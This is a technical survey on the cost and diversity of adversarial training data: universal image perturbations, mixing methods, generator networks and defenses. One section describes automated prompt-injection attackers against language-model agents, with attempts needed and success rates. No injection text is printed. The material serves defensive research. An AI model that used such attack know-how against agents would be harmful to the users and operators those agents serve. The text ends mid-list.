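Deng and Karam tested how few training images their attack needs on MINC, a dataset of material photographs with 48,875 training images. The attack trains a neural network to generate a perturbation and limits each frequency in the perturbation according to how easily people notice that frequency. Its fooling ratio stayed at the same level as they cut the training set to 1%, or about 490 images, and fell sharply below that. When they added altered copies of the images, as in ordinary classifier training, they could cut the set to about 0.1%, or roughly 50 images, and the fooling ratio dropped by about 10% at most. They got similar results on their other texture datasets.

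A developer could thus cut the computation in each pass by up to 99%, although a small set of images may need more passes. The saving may not carry over to ImageNet, because MINC has only 23 classes and 1% of it still contains about 21 images per class. The result also applies to Deng and Karam's attack rather than the 2016 algorithm.

### Attacks on language-model agents

With language-model agents, the unit of cost is an attempt: one run of the agent on a task with an injection in place, plus the work of writing the injection. He and colleagues used two search attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and a genetic search, in which one language model keeps rewriting an injection and another scores how close it came to working. The first makes up to 250 attempts per task and the second up to 248. On He and colleagues' 560 training tasks, the first could therefore take

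$$560 \times 250 = 140{,}000 \text{ agent runs}$$

Each search stops at its first success, so all these runs would produce at most 560 attacks. He and colleagues consider search impractical for building training sets. Even in testing, they used it on only 40 of their 420 tasks, because running both searches on all 420 could take 209,160 agent runs for every model and defense.

The developer can spread the compute over all tasks by using reinforcement learning to train one language model to write injections for any task, and keeping every successful injection it produces during training. He and colleagues trained two such attackers for 250 steps, RL-Hammer with 128 agent runs per step and PISmith with 64. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, RL-Hammer produced 4,282 successful injections in 32,000 runs, or one per 7.5 runs, and PISmith produced 7,132 in 16,000, or one per 2.2. Against Llama-8B,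 RL-Hammer took 19 runs per success and PISmith took 9. Many of these injections repeat a technique, so finding each new technique takes many more runs.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, compared how much computing four current tools require. Their own tool, AutoPI, needs no training. It has a language model write an injection for each technique in a list, and it can also refine one known attack. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, on three of the four task groups in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. The last column is the attack success rate, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

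| Tool | Training, GPU-hours | GPU-seconds per attempt, training included | Attempts per task, at most | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, list of techniques | none | 0.6 | 529 | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, one known attack | none | 0.6 | 601 | 86.9% |
| AutoDojo | none | 2.9 | 99 for each place an injection can go, plus 5 replays | 62.2% |
| Climbing the Hill | at least 78 | at least 4.7 | 41 | 96.9% |
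| PIMiner | about 2 | 14.5 | 32 | 81.7% |

Damianakis and Psounis set each tool's number of attempts so that the tools would use roughly equal total computation, but AutoDojo used about three times its share, and AutoPI's refinement of one attack used three quarters of its share. PIMiner uses a lot of computation because its attacking model writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt.

Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, which takes an estimated 78 GPU-hours, based on one measured training stage. Spread over 99,000 attempts, training accounts for more than half the GPU time per attempt. It would add 28 GPU-seconds to each attempt if spread over 10,000 attempts, and 0.3 if spread over a million. The tool's developers trained the released version against paid commercial models and did not report the cost.

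At 0.6 to 14.5 GPU-seconds per attempt, 140,000 attempts would take between 23 and 564 GPU-hours. This is only a rough guide to He and colleagues' case, since their search attacks, target models and tasks were different. A budget should also allow for idle hardware. Damianakis and Psounis calculated these figures from the number of tokens the models generated, at 800 tokens per GPU-second, but they reserved GPUs for 1.1 GPU-seconds per attempt for AutoPI's list of techniques and 29 for PIMiner.

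Even when each attempt is cheap, a successful attack can be expensive because most attempts fail, and diversity again adds to the expense. Across all four task groups, with 529 attempts per task, AutoPI broke 67.0% of tasks by refining one known attack but only 42.9% by working through its list of techniques. With the list, it needed about 750 attempts for each task it broke. Each new training example costs a developer more when the model already resists attacks well. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust commercial model, AutoPI needed about 44,500 attempts with the list to break 6 of 97 tasks, or 7,400 per task broken.

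## Mixing a few known perturbations into many

Akhtar et al. and Borkar et al. each computed about two dozen universal perturbations with the 2016 algorithm and combined them to make more. Combining them takes only addition and multiplication, without gradients or passes over images. Akhtar et al. made 230 synthetic perturbations for a network in about one minute under an l2 bound and nearly ten minutes under an l-infinity bound. Computing a single perturbation for GoogLeNet with the 2016 algorithm took them several hours.

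The method relies on the vulnerable directions that universal perturbations share. If the stored perturbations lie largely in a small subspace where the classifier is easy to fool, mixtures of them do too. But a mixture may not work as well as the originals. In the CaffeNet experiment described earlier, a random vector from such a subspace fooled the network less than half as often as a perturbation from the 2016 algorithm.

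### Random steps along stored perturbations

Akhtar and colleagues began with 20 training perturbations for each network and norm bound, and divided each one by its Euclidean length to get 20 directions of length 1. Under an l2 bound of 2,000, their procedure makes one synthetic perturbation $\rho$ as follows:

1. Set $\rho$ to zero.
2. Pick one of the 20 directions at random.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and the distance left to the bound, $2{,}000 - \|\rho\|_2$, and take a step of that length in the chosen direction.
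4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the length of $\rho$ reaches 2,000, then keep $\rho$.

Every step is positive, so the procedure never subtracts a stored perturbation. It also never overshoots, because each step is shorter than the distance left. In exact arithmetic it would approach 2,000 without ever reaching it, so a program needs a small tolerance or has to rely on rounding to stop.

This procedure combines several of the original perturbations. If the 20 directions are perpendicular and each step covers half the remaining distance, the first step has length 1,000, and the finished perturbation has a normalized inner product of 0.5 with the first original, or more if the procedure picks that one again. The rest comes from the other originals. In one CaffeNet example from Akhtar and colleagues, the inner product with the closest original is 0.71, which is what an equal mix of two perpendicular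 vectors would give ($1/\sqrt{2}$).

The procedure for an l-infinity bound of 10 has an extra condition:

1. Compute the average Euclidean length of the 20 stored perturbations.
2. Set $\rho$ to zero.
3. Pick one of the 20 directions at random and take a step of random length between 0 and 10.
4. Repeat step 3 until the largest entry of $\rho$ reaches 10.
5. Keep $\rho$ if its Euclidean length is at least the average from step 1. Otherwise discard it and start again.

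Without step 5, a perturbation with one large entry and many tiny ones could pass. Akhtar and colleagues ran each procedure until they had 230 synthetic perturbations and added the 20 originals, for a total of 250.

The step length printed for the l-infinity version is probably wrong. The stored perturbations for CaffeNet had an average length of about 2,850, so the entries of a typical direction are no larger than 10/2,850, or 0.0035. With steps averaging 5, an entry would need at least about 570 steps to reach 10. By then the procedure would have used each of the 20 directions at least 28 times on average, and every run would end close to the same vector, the sum of all 20. If the originals are as dissimilar as Akhtar and colleagues required, the inner product of this vector with the closest original would be below 0.5, but it is 0.83 in their l-infinity example.

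Step 5 would also discard nearly every result. When 20 unrelated patterns are added together, the largest of the 150,528 entries is over four times the typical one, so the walk would stop at a length of roughly 900. Akhtar and colleagues' program presumably took much longer steps. A reimplementation should too, and it should clip the result, since a long final step can push entries past 10.

### Repeated averaging

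Borkar and colleagues replaced the steps with weighted averages. They started with 25 stored perturbations and used this procedure:

1. Set $v$ to zero, and set the threshold $\eta$ to the smallest Euclidean length in the stored set.
2. Draw a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and pick a stored perturbation $v_{\text{new}}$ at random.
3. Replace $v$ with $\alpha v_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)v$.
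4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\|v\|_2$ exceeds $\eta$, then keep $v$.

They ran it 2,000 times for each network. The result can never break the l-infinity bound $\xi$, because every entry $x$ of $v_{\text{new}}$ and every entry $y$ of the current $v$ is within it:

$$|\alpha x + (1-\alpha) y| \le \alpha \xi + (1-\alpha)\xi = \xi$$

No clipping or rescaling is therefore necessary, which Borkar and colleagues list as an advantage over the random steps.

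They also write that the procedure works for other norms without modification. It does keep within an l2 bound, for the same reason, but it may never finish. The 2016 algorithm scales any perturbation longer than 2,000 down to exactly that length, so all the stored perturbations may have the same length. The threshold is then also 2,000, and $v$ cannot exceed it, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. To mix l2 perturbations this way, a developer has to lower the threshold, or average a fixed number of originals and scale the result back up to 2,000.

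### How much diversity does mixing add?

Neither paper reports how similar its synthetic perturbations are to one another, and the calculation below comes from neither of them.

Averaging nearly perpendicular vectors shortens them, because their entries often have opposite signs and partly cancel. Suppose $k$ originals have the same length, and every pair has a normalized inner product of $c$. The length of their equal mix, as a fraction of the length of one original, is

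$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}$$

The mix's inner product with each of its originals is also $s$. If an unseen perturbation has inner product $c$ with each of the originals, its inner product with the mix is $c/s$. The table uses $c = 0.15$, the largest inner product that Akhtar and colleagues allowed between any two perturbations.

| Mix | Length relative to one original | Inner product with closest original | Inner product with an unseen perturbation |
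|---|---|---|---|
| One original | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 88% of one, 12% of another | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Two in equal parts | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Five in equal parts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Twenty in equal parts | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Mixing the originals more evenly produces a perturbation that is shorter and less like any one of them. Borkar and colleagues' stopping rule rejects short vectors, so it tends to reject the most diverse mixtures.

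To see how strict the rule is, suppose that the longest stored perturbation is 10% longer than the shortest and that no inner product exceeds 0.15. A mixture with weights $w_i$, which add up to at most 1, then satisfies

$$\|v\|_2^2 \le (1.1\,\eta)^2 \Big(0.85 \sum_i w_i^2 + 0.15\Big)$$

For $v$ to be longer than $\eta$, the sum of the squared weights must exceed 0.796. If the largest weight is $p$, that sum is at most $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so $p$ must be at least 0.88. The other originals then have a combined weight of at most 0.12, so they can move $v$ sideways by no more than about $0.13\,\eta$, and the inner product between $v$ and the dominant original is about 0.99 or higher.

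Under these assumptions, each synthetic perturbation is nearly a copy of one original. The other originals change each entry by at most about 1.2 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the dominant one has entries of up to 10. A set of 2,000 would contain an average of 80 near-copies of each original, but the numbers would be uneven because mixtures dominated by longer originals meet the threshold more easily. The shortest original can never dominate, since any mixture made mostly of it falls below the threshold.

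The result depends on how much the lengths vary. If two originals are a third longer than the shortest and have an inner product of 0.15, an equal mix of them passes, but only by about 1%. If they are perpendicular, they have to be at least 41% longer. Such differences are possible because a perturbation within an l-infinity bound of 10 can be up to 3,880 long, while the averages that Akhtar and colleagues report are only about 2,850 for CaffeNet and VGG-F and 2,400 for GoogLeNet.

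Borkar and colleagues don't report the spread of lengths in their stored sets. They state an upper limit of 0.15 on inner products when describing their test perturbations, so applying it to the 25 stored ones is an assumption. They show a few synthetic perturbations next to their closest originals, with a map of the differences, but give no similarity scores.

Lowering the threshold would let through mixtures that are more even, but they would be weaker attacks. Under an l2 bound, a developer can scale them up again. Scaling usually fails under an l-infinity bound because, with 150,528 entries, both originals are almost always near 10 with the same sign in at least one entry. The mix is already at the bound there, even though it is 24% shorter overall. The developer could scale it up anyway and clip whatever exceeds 10, as the 2016 algorithm does after each push. Neither paper tests how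 well such perturbations fool the classifier.

### What mixing cannot add

A weighted sum of 20 vectors always lies in the space they span. The linear module described earlier would therefore gain nothing from synthetic perturbations, because it already removes every mixture of the originals. If each pair in a set of 21 perturbations has an inner product of 0.15, then 88% of the squared length of the last one lies outside the space spanned by the other 20, and no weighted sum of those 20 contains that part. Clipping can move a mixture out of the space because it isn't linear.

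A nonlinear network may still benefit from mixtures. With only 20 perturbations to learn, it could memorize each one and respond arbitrarily to patterns in between, and training on mixtures penalizes that. Akhtar and colleagues perturbed about 100,000 training images per network. With 250 perturbations, each appeared on about 400 of these images, rather than the 5,000 or so if they had used only the 20 originals.

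Mixing several originals also strengthens what they share relative to what is unique to each, which is why the inner product with an unseen perturbation rises from 0.15 to 0.34 in the table. Near-copies offer little of either benefit. Their inner product with an unseen perturbation is 0.17, and a network that has memorized the originals will probably handle the near-copies correctly too.

### The two defenses

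Akhtar and colleagues trained their Perturbation Rectifying Network on the 250 perturbations. The module takes a 224-by-224 color image and returns one of the same size. The first layer uses 3-by-3 filters to turn the image into 64 feature maps, which are grids of filter outputs. Five residual blocks follow, each with two layers of filters and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Two more layers reduce the 64 maps to 16 and then to three color channels. If the filters in the blocks are also 3 by 3, the module has only about 380,000 parameters.

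They trained on 200,000 samples, five crops from each of 40,000 images, and added a randomly chosen perturbation to each sample with a probability of 0.5. The module's output went into the frozen classifier. The training loss compared the resulting label with the label the classifier gave the clean image, even if that label was wrong. Training took at least five epochs, or about a million images.

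They trained the detector separately. It takes the grayscale difference between an image and its rectified version, and uses a discrete cosine transform to measure the strengths of the coarse and fine patterns in that difference. From these strengths, a support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, labels the image clean or perturbed. For GoogLeNet, the detector was right on 98.5% of test images with l-infinity perturbations, but on only 81.3% when they trained the system on l2 perturbations instead.

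Borkar and colleagues called their modules feature regeneration units. Each unit receives the outputs of the half of a layer's filters with the largest absolute weights. It passes them through a layer of 1-by-1 filters, two layers of 3-by-3 filters and another 1-by-1 layer, with one shortcut around the stack, and the classifier then uses the repaired outputs together with the untouched half. If $\Phi$ stands for the outputs of the selected filters, $u$ for the layer's clean input and $r$ for the perturbation of that input, the unit $D$ should satisfy two conditions:

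$$D(\Phi(u+r)) \approx \Phi(u) \quad \text{and} \quad D(\Phi(u)) \approx \Phi(u)$$

The second condition protects clean images, so this defense doesn't need a detector. The two sides need to match only in their effect on classification. Training uses the classifier's ordinary loss, computed with the correct labels on batches that mix clean and perturbed images, and changes only the units. Borkar and colleagues trained the units on one Titan X card for four epochs of ImageNet, or about five million images.

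### Does mixing improve the defense?

Akhtar and colleagues write that adding synthetic perturbations "consistently helped in early convergence and better performance" of their module. They give no scores or training curves for a module trained without synthetic perturbations, so readers can't judge the size of the gain. They also report, without figures, that the synthetic perturbations generally have lower fooling ratios than the originals but remain "in an acceptable range".

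Their supplement has no such comparison either, but it does compare the trained module with an untrained defense that removes the weakest frequency components of each image. GoogLeNet labeled 69.3% of clean test images correctly. After Akhtar and colleagues added l2 perturbations not used in training, it labeled 66.0% correctly with the module and at most 47.9% with the untrained defense. A module trained on 20 real and 230 synthetic perturbations therefore works against new perturbations from the same algorithm, but the 20 real ones alone might have been enough.

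In tests across norm bounds, a module trained only on l2 perturbations reached a restoration accuracy of 0.938 against l-infinity perturbations on GoogLeNet, compared with 0.956 for one trained on l-infinity perturbations. On VGG-F, it did slightly better than the l-infinity module, with 0.911 compared with 0.903. The l2 module had evidently learned something general about perturbations from this algorithm, but both training sets included mixtures, so these tests also can't show whether the mixtures were the reason.

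Borkar and colleagues introduced their procedure to avoid overfitting, but they didn't compare units trained with and without synthetic perturbations. When they varied the number of units on VGG-16, restoration accuracy rose from 0.91 with two units to 0.962 with six and then fell slightly, which they thought might be overfitting. On GoogLeNet, two units were enough to reach 0.97. Borkar's later doctoral dissertation, *Robust Deep Learning Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2020), has a section on generating synthetic perturbations, but its lists of tables and figures include no comparison with and without them.

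Feature regeneration holds up well against stronger and unfamiliar attacks, as the earlier tables show, but the 2,000 synthetic perturbations may not be the reason. If the 25 originals had similar lengths, the units trained on little more than 25 patterns at slightly different strengths, and the good results must have come from the design or the much larger set of images. If the lengths varied widely, mixing may have contributed. Borkar and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the 25 lengths and the inner products between the synthetic perturbations and their closest originals.

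The gains from mixing may also be modest, because a set of mixtures prepared in advance does not change during training. The ten perturbations on which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F did not change either, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* finds that such training helps only marginally because the perturbations are fixed. Mixing takes so little computation that a developer could make new mixtures for every batch, so that the defense never sees the same one twice. But these would still be mixtures of the same originals and would not adapt to the defense as it learns.

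### What to measure before relying on mixing

The first check takes a few minutes and requires no training. The developer computes the Euclidean lengths of the originals, then the inner product of each synthetic perturbation with its closest original and with the other synthetic ones. If most of the products with the closest original are above 0.95, the procedure is copying the originals. If the synthetic perturbations are all similar to one another, the procedure is probably averaging too many originals, as the l-infinity procedure of Akhtar and colleagues would with the printed step length.

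Next, the developer should measure the fooling ratios of a sample of synthetic perturbations on images not used to compute the originals, and compare them with those of the originals and of random noise of the same length. The defense learns little about attacks from a mixture that fools the classifier no more often than noise does. There is no established cutoff between the fooling ratios of noise and the originals, and Akhtar and colleagues give no minimum for their synthetic perturbations.

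Whether mixing helps the defense can only be determined by training it more than once. Three versions would be enough, with the same images and the same number of updates:

- one trained on the originals alone
- one trained on the originals and randomly weakened copies of them
- one trained on the originals and the mixtures

The second version is needed because averaging also varies the strength of the perturbations, which might help by itself. A module like the Perturbation Rectifying Network trains on about a million images per run, so the two extra runs process less than 2% of the 115 million images needed to train an ImageNet classifier from scratch. The developer should then test each version on real perturbations set aside before mixing, as Akhtar and colleagues did with five of their 25. If the developer mixes first and splits afterward, parts of the test perturbations end up in the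 training set and the score will be too high.

Repeating the comparison with 5, 10 and 20 originals is also useful. If the score on the reserved perturbations keeps rising with each added original, even when the training set includes mixtures, computing more real perturbations will help more than mixing. With a fast attack and a modern GPU, computing 100 real perturbations for a classifier of this size may take only a few hours, so it is now fair to compare a defense trained on 100 real perturbations with one trained on 25 and their mixtures.

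## Training a network to generate varied perturbations

Mixing can only recombine perturbations that a developer already has. A developer can instead train a second neural network, a generator, that turns random numbers into universal perturbations. The generator needs training only once, and each new perturbation then takes a single pass through it.

In *NAG* (Network for Adversary Generation, 2017), Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues trained such a generator for each of seven ImageNet classifiers. They adapted the design from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. In NAG, the classifier under attack replaces the second network, and its parameters stay frozen.

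### NAG's two loss terms

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors, each with ten entries between −1 and 1, and let the generator turn each one into a perturbation. Its last layer keeps every entry between −10 and 10, so the perturbation always meets the l-infinity bound.
2. Add one perturbation to each image in a batch.
3. Shuffle the perturbations and add them to the same images again, so that each image has two different attacked versions.
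4. Run the clean and attacked images through the classifier, compute the loss and update the generator.

The loss has a fooling term and a diversity term:

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_d, \qquad L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c), \qquad L_d = -\sum_{n} d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta'_n)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and $q'_c$ is its confidence in that label after the attack. The fooling term is near zero when this confidence is near zero, and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. In the diversity term, $\delta_n$ and $\delta'_n$ are the two perturbations added to image $x_n$, $f$ is the output of a chosen layer of the classifier, and $d$ is a distance. The term falls as the layer's outputs for the two perturbed copies of the image move further apart.

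Mopuri and colleagues tried separating the classifier's responses at two internal layers and at the final layer of class probabilities. The fooling ratios differed by less than two percentage points, but the final layer gave visibly more varied patterns, so the published version of NAG separates the classifier's predictions rather than its internal features.

NAG's fooling ratio, averaged over 100 samples, was 94.1% for VGG-F, 90.4% for GoogLeNet and 87.2% for ResNet-152, compared with 93.7%, 78.9% and 84.0% for the 2016 algorithm. NAG did worse only on VGG-16, with 77.6% compared with 78.3%. A single generator trained against all seven classifiers at once fooled them on 80% of images on average.

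NAG's training leveled off after 60 to 70 passes through 10,000 images. Each pass needs gradients for two attacked versions of every image, so training takes about 1.3 million gradients in total. The direct gradient method described earlier needs about 100,000 per perturbation, so training the generator takes about as many gradients as computing 13 perturbations directly. Using fewer images is risky, because the fooling ratio for ResNet-152 dropped from 87.2% to 61.5% with 1,000 training images instead of 10,000.

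### What the 48.6% gain means

To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues looked at the labels that VGG-F gave to 50,000 attacked images. They averaged the label counts over ten NAG perturbations and found that the 257 most common labels made up 95% of the predictions. For the 2016 algorithm, 173 labels were enough. The reported gain of 48.6% is the ratio of these two numbers:

$$\frac{257}{173} - 1 \approx 0.486$$

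The 48.6% figure doesn't mean that NAG fools more images or that its perturbations differ that much more from one another. The average could be high even if all ten perturbations were identical, because it would equal the value for one of them, and a single perturbation can send different images to hundreds of labels.

The count also depends on the attack's strength. Images that the perturbation fails to fool keep their labels, which are spread over all 1,000 classes, so a weaker attack tends to get a higher count. This didn't matter much on VGG-F, where NAG and the 2016 algorithm have nearly equal fooling ratios. It does matter in the experiment where Mopuri and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of the diversity term on ResNet-50:

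| Weight of the diversity term | Fooling ratio | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the fooling ratio by 2.4 points. Raising it further to 10 added only 33 more labels and lowered the ratio by over ten points. Some of those 33 probably came from the additional images that kept their labels.

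### Generators without a diversity term

A fooling loss alone gives a generator no reason to vary its output. If $\ell(\delta)$ is the average fooling loss of a perturbation $\delta$ over all images, then for any generator $G$ with random input $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G(z))\big] \ge \min_{\delta} \ell(\delta)$$

A generator can reach the minimum by ignoring its input and always returning the single best perturbation, a failure called mode collapse. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) make the same argument for perturbations of individual images in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. To prevent collapse, they add the entropy of the perturbations, a measure of how spread out they are, to the generator's objective.

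Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator with only a fooling loss. For universal perturbations, they fed it one fixed noise pattern throughout training, so each generator learned to produce one strong perturbation. Under an l2 bound of 2,000, the perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 94.9% of images, compared with 84.5% for the 2016 algorithm, but it fooled ResNet-152 on only 79.5%, compared with 88.5%. They suggest that a different input pattern would give a different perturbation, but don't measure how different. A second version makes a perturbation for each input image in 0.28 milliseconds, but it still converged to simple patterns that work on most images.

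In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) describe a generator that receives a new random vector of 100 numbers each time and is also trained without a diversity term. During training, they compared pairs of samples using structural similarity, an index that compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, the index never rose above 0.8, while the average squared difference between samples kept growing. The samples were alike in structure, but the generator had not collapsed to one pattern. Varying the noise barely weakened the attack, as error rates on three CIFAR-10 classifiers were within one percentage point of those with fixed noise.

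A diversity term may therefore be unnecessary in some cases. Mopuri and colleagues didn't train NAG with the diversity term's weight set to zero, which would have shown how much the term contributes.

### Do defenders gain?

Mopuri and colleagues recommend NAG as a source of attacks for adversarial training but report no defense trained on it. Hayes and Danezis retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on samples from their own generator, trained a new generator against the result, and repeated this for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier labeled nearly all samples from the latest generator correctly, but the next generator still produced perturbations that fooled it. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last. Retraining on an unlimited supply of samples from one generator thus left the classifier vulnerable to new perturbations, much as VGG-F was after Moosavi-Dezfooli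 and colleagues retrained it on a pool of ten.

In *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), Baytaş and Deb trained the generator and the classifier together instead of in rounds. The generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation within an l-infinity bound of 8, without seeing the image or the classifier's gradient for it. It learns to maximize the optimal transport distance between clean and attacked images, which is the least total movement needed to turn one batch's internal features into the other's. The classifier learns to label the attacked images correctly and to keep the same distance small. Although the generator's objective has no separate diversity term, Baytaş and Deb expect variety from the random input and from comparing whole batches instead of single images.

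They tested the classifier on CIFAR-10 against one-step and multi-step gradient attacks, AdvGAN (a generator trained to attack it), and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The table compares their results with those of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

| Test | Robustness-via-Synthesis | Adversarial training |
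|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.2% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |
| AdvGAN | 72.4% | 85.0% |

The defense keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy, but its robustness shrinks as the attacks get stronger. When the Carlini-Wagner attack goes from 20 to 100 steps, the defense's accuracy falls by almost 14 points to 27.5%, while adversarial training loses half a point. More steps might well lower the defense's accuracy further. It also does worse than adversarial training against AdvGAN, even though only the defense was trained on generated perturbations. On CIFAR-100, it does better than adversarial training under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, with 38.3% accuracy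 compared to 22.9%.

Baytaş and Deb's results also call for caution because they didn't test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that counts an image as correct only if it withstands all four. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found that AutoAttack almost always estimated robustness better than the original tests of the defenses it was tried on. Baytaş and Deb took their distance measure from feature scattering, an earlier defense. Dong and colleagues found that feature scattering kept 68.8% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 37.4% when an image had to withstand every attack they tried.

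It is also doubtful that varied perturbations produced the gains. Without the distance term in the classifier's loss, accuracy against a 20-step projected gradient descent attack fell from 57.5% to 24.6%, even with the same generator. Baytaş and Deb didn't test the same loss with a fixed pool of perturbations or with random noise, so most of the benefit may come from the loss.

They argue that the method takes less computation than adversarial training but give no running times. Each update needs two gradient computations, one for the generator and one for the classifier. Adversarial training with a seven-step attack needs eight, so an update with this method should take about a quarter of the time.

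Dong and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that variety helps, because they compared their method with adversarial training on the same network. Their most accurate version learns a separate distribution of perturbations for each image. Samples from this distribution were on average 1.95 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.56 for repeated runs of projected gradient descent. The trained classifier withstood every attack on 50.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 48.3% for adversarial training. A faster version with a generator reached 50.0%. The gain is real but small. The generator receives the image and two gradients from the current classifier, since earlier work had found that images alone gave poor results. The attacker network in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) can also take gradients as input and trains jointly with the classifier.

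### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, returned to training the generator in advance. They trained it for ten passes through the data, each time against a classifier with new random parameters, so that it couldn't specialize in one network. They then used the frozen generator to perturb the training images of a new classifier. Because the generator has no random input, it always perturbs a given image the same way, so the variety has to come from other changes to the images.

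On CIFAR-10, the generator alone gave 25.1% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent. Erasing random patches and blending altered copies of each image gave 33.6% without the generator and 51.2% with it. However, Wang and colleagues elsewhere report 48.8% for the same combination with the generator. Training took just under seven hours on one graphics card, compared with almost eleven for adversarial training.

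These robust accuracies are hard to trust. The adversarially trained model scored 49.0% under the one-step attack and 68.0% under the ten-step attack, although the ten-step attack should do at least as much damage. The ten-step attack was probably too weak or used a different norm bound. The evaluation also didn't include AutoAttack.

Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps, could in principle generate more varied attacks. But they typically need hundreds of steps for each adversarial image, as Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *TAIGen*. Their attack needs only 3 to 20 steps, but an ordinary generator needs just one pass, and they don't use the attack to train a defense. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves adversarial training by using diffusion models to supply extra images and internal features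 for the classifier to match, but doesn't use them to generate perturbations.

### Checking for mode collapse

A generator that repeats one highly effective perturbation still has a high fooling ratio, so a high ratio can't reveal mode collapse, but three other checks can.

**Pairwise similarity.** The developer draws about 100 samples and computes the normalized inner product of every pair. Values near 1 mean that the generator keeps producing nearly the same pattern. Low values are less conclusive because the inner product compares patterns pixel by pixel, so a texture shifted by a few pixels may have a product near zero with the original. This may be why Mopuri and colleagues describe perturbations from the 2016 algorithm as very similar, even though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found low inner products. Structural similarity, or distances between the classifier's internal features,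 can catch some of these cases. Tracking a diversity score during training also helps. *AdvSynGNN* (2026), which concerns classifiers of networks of linked items, tracks the entropy of the generator's changes to the links.

**Spread of wrong labels.** Counting wrong labels separately for each image is better than averaging over images as Mopuri and colleagues did. The developer adds 20 sampled perturbations to the same image, counts the different wrong labels, and repeats this for a few hundred images. With a collapsed generator, each image gets about one wrong label, however many labels appear across the whole set. In one example of this kind, four samples from NAG gave one image four different wrong labels. Because NAG's diversity term directly separates predictions, the developer should also use a check that NAG was not trained on.

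To test how varied a generator's perturbations are, the developer trains a small defense on one set of its samples. The developer then attacks the defense with new samples from the same generator, followed by samples from a second generator trained on the original classifier from a different random start. If the defense stops the first generator's new samples but not the second's, the first generator covers only part of the possible perturbations. A third generator, trained against the defended classifier, shows which perturbations an attacker could still find.

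### Choosing between mixing and a generator

Mixing requires only stored perturbations, while training a generator requires the classifier's gradients and, for ImageNet, roughly 10,000 images. Mixing is therefore the right choice for a developer who has a couple of dozen perturbations and can't compute the classifier's gradients again, or who wants a quick first version of a defense.

If the developer has access to gradients, the choice between computing perturbations directly and training a generator depends on how many are needed. For a dozen or so, direct computation takes less computing time than training a generator. For several hundred, a generator takes less, even if it trains longer than NAG. Hayes and Danezis's 150 passes over 40,000 images, for example, require about 6 million gradients, roughly as many as computing 60 perturbations directly. A developer who uses generators should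 train at least two from different random starts, use one for training the defense and reserve the other for testing it.

A generator can also find patterns outside the space that the stored perturbations span, which mixing cannot do. None of these papers trains the same defense on both kinds of data, but Borkar and colleagues' tests suggest that the difference matters. On CaffeNet, their defense, trained on mixtures, recovered about half of the accuracy lost to NAG's perturbations, but 94% of the accuracy lost to new perturbations from the algorithm that produced the mixed ones. If a generator fails the checks above, though, its thousands of samples are no more useful than a few stored perturbations, and mixing real ones is the better use of the developer's time.

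## Making new perturbations during training

A stored set of perturbations and a generator trained in advance both stay the same while the defended model changes. The third option is to compute new perturbations against the current model at every update, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training does for each image. This takes a lot of computation, which researchers have reduced by sharing one perturbation among many images or by using a cruder attack.

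### What multi-step training costs

An attack with $k$ steps adds $k$ gradient computations before every update, and each requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training therefore needs eight per update. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the seven-step program on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, training a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 4,966 minutes, or almost three and a half days.

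Wong and colleagues cut this to 69 minutes without reducing the number of steps. They used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let them train for 40 epochs instead of 205. They also used a different network, so the two times aren't strictly comparable. Still, if multi-step training is too slow, it is better to modernize the training schedule before weakening the attack.

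### One perturbation for all images

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep a single universal perturbation $\delta$ and update it alongside the weights. Each batch goes through four steps:

1. Add $\delta$ to every image and update the weights on the result.
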